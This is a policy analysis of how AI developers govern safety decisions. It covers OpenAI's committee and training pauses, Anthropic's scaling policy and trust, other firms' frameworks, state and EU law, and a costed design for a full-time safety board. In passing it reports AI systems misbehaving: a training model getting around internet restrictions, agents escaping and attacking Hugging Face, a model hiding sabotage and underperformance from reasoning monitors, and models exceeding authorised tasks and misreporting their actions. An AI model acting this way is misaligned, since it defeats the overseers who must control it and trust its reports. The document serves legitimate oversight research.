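On 20 September, about a month later, a model in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task was to find information about a person who had published a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

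But staff did not stop the run until about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is five times the limit. OpenAI said people were confused about whether they should have stopped the run because it had not stopped automatically as expected. The alert may not have had the highest priority, in which case the rule did not strictly apply, but the rule was surely meant for events like an agent reaching the live internet from a supposedly sealed environment.

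OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI announcement. The report also describes Control Room, a new system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

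Control Room should make a stop faster once somebody has ordered it, but much of the delay in September seems to have come from people not knowing whether to give the order. A rule that makes three teams jointly responsible lets each wait for the others. OpenAI could make one named person on each shift responsible for stopping a flagged run when the 30 minutes are up, and require a body outside the project to approve the restart.

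The company also replayed records of the July incident through its new monitoring. The system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this incident, so a new kind of escape would be a harder test. The September case also shows that alerts only help if staff act on them.

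### Releasing one Astra and holding back another

By the start of September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, with access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning.

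There was evidence on both sides of that decision. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of trouble, and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose or carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI still thought the balance favoured Astra because it was less likely to break safety restrictions in the first place.

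Reasonable people could disagree about a model that behaves better but whose misbehaviour is harder to detect. The monitoring used to detect it was also one of OpenAI's main safeguards against another escape. Companies have safety committees to make this sort of judgement, but the safety overview does not identify the people who made this one.

OpenAI later decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

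Holding back a model that is better at finishing its work is a sacrifice for a company with strong competitors. The decision suggests that someone at OpenAI can stop a release over a model's behaviour, even when its abilities have not crossed a new threshold. In the CBS account, Jain gave the reasons but did not say who has that authority.

| Decision | Body known to have acted | What OpenAI's public statements leave open |
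|---|---|---|
| Two formal requests for delay, by May 2026 | Safety and Security Committee | Which models, why and for how long |
| Two-week training pause, summer 2026 | None named | Who ordered it and who let training resume |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | None named | Whether either committee approved it |
| Second pause, September | None named | Who ordered it and who ended it |
| Decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | None named | Whether a committee asked for it or managers proposed it |

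OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says only that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. That wording would be true whether the committees examined every case or very few.

It matters who made a decision, even when the decision was good. If managers proposed every pause themselves, they deserve credit, but nobody has learned whether the committee could have forced a pause on them. That power could matter later if the next chief executive is less careful or the same managers come under more pressure from a rival. OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing secrets by naming in each announcement the bodies that recommended, approved and reviewed the decision.

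### The critics' case

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report accepts that the committee has used its power to delay releases. Its main complaint is that the committee lacks the means to oversee a company of OpenAI's size. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to make grants, and had not appointed a chief executive.

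In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Directors with other jobs cannot examine that much evidence without staff.

The committee may have staff who were never publicly announced, and OpenAI may have lent it some of its own. But when asked in the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A committee needs a few people who can read test results and tell its members which questions to ask, even if it doesn't run its own research programme.

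The second complaint is that the two boards are nearly the same. The report counted ten directors of the nonprofit, and all but one, Kolter, also sat on the company's board. It found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large customers of OpenAI.

Sharing directors keeps the nonprofit well informed and avoids hostility between the boards. It also means that most of the nonprofit's directors are overseeing company decisions for which they are jointly responsible. The rule that they must put the mission first on safety matters should help, but it is hard for an outsider, or even a director, to tell whether commercial interests have influenced a judgement about risk.

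OpenAI generally maintains that it has the right structure and is strengthening it. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, and credits the two attorneys general with helping to improve the arrangement. These statements do not answer the question about staff.

### What Paul Christiano's appointment changes

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has tested advanced models for the US government. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

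This appears to meet the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, before the late October deadline. The committee also gains a member who can question technical evidence in detail alongside Kolter, and who can listen to the company's directors without sharing their duties. Most of the other directors still sit on both boards.

Christiano's appointment does less to address the shortage of time. He kept a post as senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the committee gained another member with a job elsewhere. To deal with the conflict of interest, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations at the center. One expert member is also no substitute for a staff, and the other members might defer to him on hard technical questions, much as some boards defer to their executives.

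Christiano is unlikely to be complacent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Christiano added that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify from outside.

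### A letter from dismissed staff, and a missing report

A committee without its own staff depends heavily on employees who are willing to tell it about problems. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They addressed their response, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking information to the press, said they had acted within the company's norms for working with outside experts, and asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such work. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

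The letter gives only their side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But if employees believe they could be fired for raising a concern, the committee will hear fewer concerns. The committee could limit the damage by having its own lawyer or investigator review any dismissal of safety staff, and by giving employees a confidential way to reach it without going through their managers.

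The attorneys general also required OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, which would be a natural place to explain what the committee has done. The first was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover how the committee had used its authority, what staff and money the committee had, and when it learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. No report seems to have appeared by early December.

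## How other AI developers organise the same decisions, and what the law requires

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no committee with the standing of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. One executive oversees compliance with its safety rules, two directors form a safety and risk committee, and an outside trust can elect most of the board. Anthropic changed much of this in 2026, when it rewrote its safety framework in February and when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November.

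### Anthropic's officer, chief executive and board

Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure the company follows the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the role to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Before the 2026 rewrite, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, and kept the board and the trust informed.

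This arrangement is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but a chief science officer who rules on a new model is partly judging their colleagues' work.

Several checks partly make up for this. Staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic (2026) also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are worried but not sure enough to make an accusation.

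The most important check is probably the Risk Report, which Anthropic has committed to publishing every three to six months. It covers all public models, plus any internal ones that add significant risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead with them. Staff with "regular" clearance can read it without redactions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's critical reading of the company's share prospectus. If even a tenth of them have this clearance, several hundred people could notice a misleading claim. Outsiders get much less, and the policy requires an independent review only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted the report significantly.

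In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its own rules in small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Disclosing the lapse and changing the rule was more honest than NASA's practice before the Columbia accident, when managers stopped meeting daily without changing the rule, although Anthropic set the new deadline itself.

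According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee has two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan brings useful experience from an industry that routinely stops trials over safety. But he also runs a very large company, and the research on busy directors suggests that this will limit what he notices at Anthropic. The committee depends on one member whenever the other is away or has a conflict of interest.

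### The end of the commitment to pause

The original policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and release.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protecting models from theft by the most capable governments has become a recommendation for the industry. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

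Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time one finished. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, and that governments had been slow to act.

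Competition was the central reason. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The old rule had another flaw, which any body that works with thresholds could share. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It decided that the model could not, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had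 dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk even though it had not declared the threshold crossed. The new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could double the pace of AI progress.

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, while describing the danger as unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying the release would attract less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They argued that Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if no company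 can realistically slow down alone.

Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably, partly because the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not follow.

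That is a fair defence of the honesty of the change, but it leaves a gap in how Anthropic makes decisions. The company has replaced a rule with case-by-case judgement, so who makes those judgements now matters more. Williams and Freund suggested an easy remedy: the board should have to approve any model above a certain level of ability before its release.

The policy does require both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report in one situation, when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already create. A check is sensible here, since every company in a race can make that argument about the others. But the board and the trust would be approving a report that comes out every few months, not the release itself, and the trustees may find it hard to reject the reasoning once customers are using the model.

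Anthropic's share prospectus gives investors conflicting indications of whether the company would be willing to stop. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns its public mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Executives who have told shareholders about that plan and that risk would find it hard to explain a long pause.

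### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But in an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can vote the directors out. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give some of that power to people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026), serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

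The trust has five seats. In October 2026 it had four known members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, relaying a Fortune story, reported that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies. All four trustees have other work, and two run organisations. It is not known how many hours they spend on the trust or whether it has its own staff.

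Anthropic originally designed the trust to include trustees with expertise in AI safety. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined OpenAI's committee in September, was an early trustee. The current four are an economist, a physicist, a national security specialist and a global health leader, which helps explain why thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Stubbs, the physicist, has written about the difficulty of reproducing research that uses AI. He can probably read technical evidence better than most directors, but he would still need help to judge whether a test for sabotage was any good.

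The trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. It started with one of five seats and gained a majority, four of seven, when Narasimhan joined. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, normally breaks a tie, so for more than four months his side could have won any vote that divided the board between these two groups. The directors may never have split this way, but the trust lost its majority through a vacancy it could have filled, much as the board that oversees American nuclear weapons sites lost its quorum.

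The public share offering brought further limits. Anthropic's seven founders received a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. Under the new arrangement, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

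Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told the New York Times that these changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed (republished in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). The trust can still block a board made up entirely of the founders' choices, but it isn't guaranteed a majority if the founders object to its seventh candidate.

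Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend its powers. After reading the 2026 prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The employees vote on such matters through a special class of share, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The founders and employees may care more about safety than outside investors do, but the trust is supposed to check their work.

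In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust some powers closer to the company's daily decisions. The trust must receive regular briefings, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and approves the choice of reviewers. The company must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Suppose the trustees learn at one of these briefings that Anthropic will release a model in a week, and they think it is unsafe. They have no known power to order a delay, and they cannot dismiss the chief executive. They could ask for an outside review, but it would probably take longer than a week. They could urge the directors they elected to act, and replace them if they refused, but the new directors would then have to persuade or outvote the founders. The trust can therefore do little more than advise on a single release, and its power over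 the board is better suited to changing the company's priorities slowly.

Yoshino and Lemos, of Meta's Oversight Board, praised the trust as innovative but objected that it works in "near-total opacity". They criticised its unpublished governing agreement, its one-year terms and the shareholders' poorly understood powers to override it. The short terms seem the least serious of these problems, because the other trustees, not the company, decide on renewal. The secrecy is harder to defend, because outsiders cannot tell how strong the trust is without knowing who can change it and by what majority.

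### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have given more of this work to groups of senior employees. The details here come from documents they published in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise such documents often, so a comparison of the two companies today would need the current versions.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which the chief operating officer co-chaired, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with the risks of future systems that could match people at most tasks. Both were closer to senior councils than to dedicated bodies, because their leaders had other major roles.

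The councils had considerable formal authority, though. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability needed a safety case, a written argument that its risks were acceptable. Google could release the model only after an appropriate governance body had found the case adequate. This is approval in advance, the highest level of authority, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. The framework also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It did not name a single body that always had the final say, which could cause confusion if the councils disagreed.

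Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had bypassed the board. In late 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing on users in India, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained an early version of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first disputed this, then acknowledged that it had run a small test with an early version of the model without the board's prior approval.

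The test may have been too small to harm anyone, but it suggests that engineers may not think of a limited trial as a release. A charter should therefore define release by who can reach the model, so that a test on a few thousand members of the public counts. It could also require the system that gives outside users access to new models to check for the body's approval first, so that nobody has to remember to ask.

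Another weakness of a joint body is that each company has its own executives and deadlines, and neither can discipline the other's staff. Under Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on deploying its most capable models. That arrangement is clearer, but it returns the decision to senior managers.

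### Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI and G42

The other four developers' frameworks from 2025 also relied mostly on managers. At Meta, a leadership team could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. The company planned to stop development if a model posed a critical risk that it could not reduce. Amazon's senior leaders reviewed the evidence on safeguards as part of a "go/no-go" decision before release. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, planned to make named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Naming risk owners makes clear who should act, but a lone employee may find it hard to resist the head of the company.

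G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, came closest to a dedicated body. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consisted of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of the four was responsible for building or selling models. All were managers, however, so the board had a dedicated agenda but was not independent of the chief executive.

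The table compares all of these arrangements with OpenAI's board committee. The last column gives the date of the information.

| Developer and body | Members | Main job elsewhere? | Decisions covered | Power to stop | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | One executive | Yes, when Kaplan took the role | Compliance with the scaling policy | Shared with the chief executive before 2026 | 2024–2025 |
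| Anthropic, safety and risk committee | Two directors | Yes, for at least one | Unknown | Unknown | October 2026 |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four known trustees, five seats | Yes | Some Risk Reports, election of directors | Indirect, through the board | October 2026 |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the nonprofit | Yes | Release and other safety and security matters | Can halt a release | December 2026 |
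| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Senior staff | Yes, for their leaders | Release and some internal deployment | Approval in advance above a threshold | September 2025 |
| Microsoft, responsible executives | Executives or their delegates | Yes | Deployment of the most capable models | Final decision | February 2025 |
| Meta, leadership team | Senior managers | Yes | Development and release | Can withhold approval | 2025 |
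| Amazon, senior leadership | Senior managers | Yes | Release | Go/no-go decision | February 2025 |
| SpaceXAI, risk owners | Named employees | Not specified | One kind of risk each | Not specified | August 2025 |
| G42, Frontier AI Governance Board | Four office-holders | Yes, in related work | Operation of its most capable models | Reviews and escalates | February 2025 |

OpenAI has the clearest record of using such a power, as its committee has formally requested a delay twice. Staff are harder to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ many safety researchers, but these researchers work for the companies, and neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's committee is known to have analysts who answer to it alone.

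### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on how the largest AI developers manage catastrophic risks, but none of these laws requires a full-time safety body.

The European rules regulate a company's internal organisation most extensively. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by then into line. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, whose safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey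 the Act and show its compliance another way.

Companies that follow the safety chapter have to divide responsibility for severe risks into four jobs:

1. Overseeing how the company manages the risks, which a board committee or an independent council can do.
2. Managing the risks, which belongs to executives and the managers under them.
3. Supporting and monitoring that work, which should fall to someone who is not directly in charge of the risky activity.
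4. Checking independently that the system works, for example through internal audit or outside assessors.

Signatories must give the people with these jobs appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Signatories must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it.

This is the only one of the three regimes that addresses resources directly, but it gives no figure, so "appropriate" could mean two analysts or 50. The requirement still gives a regulator grounds to ask how a committee of part-time directors checks what managers tell it. A company that followed the code closely would have a good answer, such as that the committee has a secretariat with its own budget and access to the original test results.

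California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance practices that make sure this happens.

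The company chooses those practices. It could comply by giving every decision to its chief executive, as long as it disclosed that arrangement and followed it. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped a change like Anthropic's in February, although Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

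SB 53 has stronger requirements on reporting information. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. They must also let certain staff who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This gives a board some knowledge that does not depend on a manager's summary. Quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency, however. OpenAI's agents were using their improvised message board about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, so a quarterly report could have come too late.

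New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. Lawmakers then amended it to resemble California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets each company choose who makes the decisions. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

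California can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so it takes in that much in about 15 minutes. The European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic that would be about $1 billion, which could pay for a large safety staff for many years.

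## Sizing a full-time safety board for an AI developer

As far as outsiders know, no leading AI developer has a safety board whose members serve full-time. Whether a company needs one depends largely on how many hours the work takes. The estimate here is for an imaginary company about the size of Anthropic or OpenAI. The numbers of cases and hours are assumptions, and a real company should replace them with figures from its own records.

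### The workload

| Kind of case | Cases a year | Hours of each member's time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 12 | 25 | 300 |
| Large training runs | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| Internal deployments | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Serious incidents | 15 | 12 | 180 |
| Total | 53 | | 860 |

Reading takes up much of this time. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and safety tests. The one for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. At two minutes a page, it takes almost 11 hours to read. Each member then has about 14 hours left to question the testers, look at original results, argue with colleagues and agree on written reasons.

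Directors of American public companies spend an average of 242 hours a year on all the work of a board, including travel, according to Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024). The safety cases alone would take about 3.6 times as long. A smaller survey a year earlier put the average at 321 hours. Spencer Stuart's research that year also found that only 18% of public-company directors spent ten or more hours a month on their audit committee. Ten hours a month would cover fewer than five releases a year and leave no time for other work.

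A full-time member works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, roughly twice the 860 hours the cases would take. So ordinary directors could not do this work alongside their other duties, but the cases alone would not fill a full-time job.

### Checking the numbers against Anthropic's year

Anthropic released 13 models between February and November 2026, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models as one because they differ only in their safeguards. That is close to the assumed 12, but not every release needs 25 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already released. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were weaker than earlier models. If these four took 10 hours each and the other nine took 30, the total would be 310 hours, almost the same as in the table.

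Anthropic had also disclosed about ten serious incidents by September. It found four break-ins to real systems when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an 11-month lapse. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists at least four more incidents, including one in which a model was trained directly on misaligned behaviour and another in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. The four break-ins could reasonably be counted as one or two cases, but Anthropic has probably also had incidents it did not publish, so 15 a year seems plausible.

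Outsiders can't check the other two numbers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no public signals, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. Anthropic's August risk report did disclose two internal models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), one of them, Model 2, was more capable than Mythos 5, and the company had no plans to release it. A board that reviewed only releases would therefore never have ruled on it.

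METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had warned about this gap in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). The paper compares safety testing before release to crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main risk is to the customer. But a dangerous model can do harm before it has any customers. The 20 internal deployments should therefore include new permissions, such as letting agents change the code that trains their successors, as well as new models.

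### Full-time or part-time

Members also have work that does not belong to any one case. A reasonable allowance might be:

- 100 hours for urgent duty, at 10 hours in each of 10 weeks on call
- 180 hours for talking to staff and reading the log of concerns that did not reach the board
- 120 hours for re-examining 12 past approvals
- 140 hours for emergency exercises and keeping up with research

This adds 540 hours. The hours per case are the least certain part of the estimate, so the next table halves and doubles them.

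| Hours per case | Case hours a year | Compared with a director's 242 hours | Case hours plus 540 | Share of a full-time year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 430 | 1.8 times | 970 | 57% |
| As assumed | 860 | 3.6 times | 1,400 | 82% |
| Double | 1,720 | 7.1 times | 2,260 | 133% |

The middle estimate of the workload leaves 300 hours in reserve. If the workload were half that estimate, members could work about three days a week, like the outside members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. If it were twice the estimate, even full-time members could not keep up.

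Busy months would use some of that reserve. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October, so a board would probably have been reviewing all three at about the same time. At 25 hours each, the three reviews would take a member 75 hours, but a member has only about 72 hours a month for all cases if the 860 hours are spread evenly. Part-time members with other jobs would have had to put off everything else or rush the reviews.

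On these numbers, full-time membership is sensible, though not the only option. A company with half as many cases could start with members working three days a week, if they can work longer weeks when needed.

### Two published proposals

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five questions for a company to answer: what the board is responsible for, what its legal structure is, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions are binding, and what resources it needs. They list options under each question but recommend few outright, because they think the right choice depends heavily on the company.

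They describe full-time work as about 40 hours a week and part-time work as 15 to 20, so the 860 hours of cases, at 16 or 17 hours a week, would be part-time work. None of the outside boards they knew of in 2023 seemed to require full-time work. Axon's board held only two official meetings a year.

They think an outside board can bind a company through a contract, whereas an internal one relies on good relations with managers or directors. But if the company ignores a ruling, the worst legal consequence is paying damages for breach of contract, which may be small compared with the value of releasing a model on time. An automatic check for the board's approval would help, and it could cover large training runs as well as releases.

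The proposed rule of thumb for board size is "more cases, more members", but extra members reduce each member's workload only if they divide the cases. If all ten members of a board read every case, each still works 860 hours.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed an internal deployment oversight board in 2025 because it was concerned about two dangers that could develop out of public view. A model with goals its developers did not intend could influence the research that produces its successors, or a few people could use advanced models to gain power that nobody else could check.

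With the numbers assumed here, a board for internal deployments alone would need 200 hours a year from each member, or 380 (about a day a week) if it also covered training runs. Such a part-time board would be much easier to set up than a full-time one, but a second group would have to learn about the same model before its release. A single board that follows a model from training onwards avoids this and is more likely to notice when a later account of the model contradicts an earlier one.

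### A model charter

The charter below is for one board that covers all four kinds of case. The company's directors act as the senior council.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Members | Five, full-time, with single five-year terms that end in different years. Three make a quorum |
| Staff | Ten, whom the board hires and dismisses: six technical analysts, a secretary, a lawyer, an investigator and a records officer |
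| Weekly calendar | New cases and the log of concerns on Monday, decisions on Thursday, reading and interviews on the other days |
| Urgent duty | One member and one analyst on call at all times, changing every week |
| Power to stop | Approval in advance for releases, large training runs and internal deployments. The member on duty can stop any of them at once, and only the board can restart it |
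| Default rule | The operation waits for up to ten working days, or five for an internal deployment. Then the directors decide |
| Referral upward | The first case of its kind, any case on which a member objects in writing, and any refusal the chief executive appeals |
| Published record | Every quarter: the number of cases of each kind, the decisions, the time each took, and every time the directors overruled the board |

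A similar calculation gives the number of analysts. If they spend 200 hours on each release and each training run, 60 on each internal deployment and 120 on each incident, the work takes 6,600 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs. The other two analysts cover busy periods and help re-examine old approvals.

The charter also has to define what counts as a release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent system cards and addenda in late November, including one for a tool that classifies images. Eight full reviews would take 200 hours, so the board should fully review only new models, new dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. Everything else could go to members as a two-page notice, and any member could ask for a full review.

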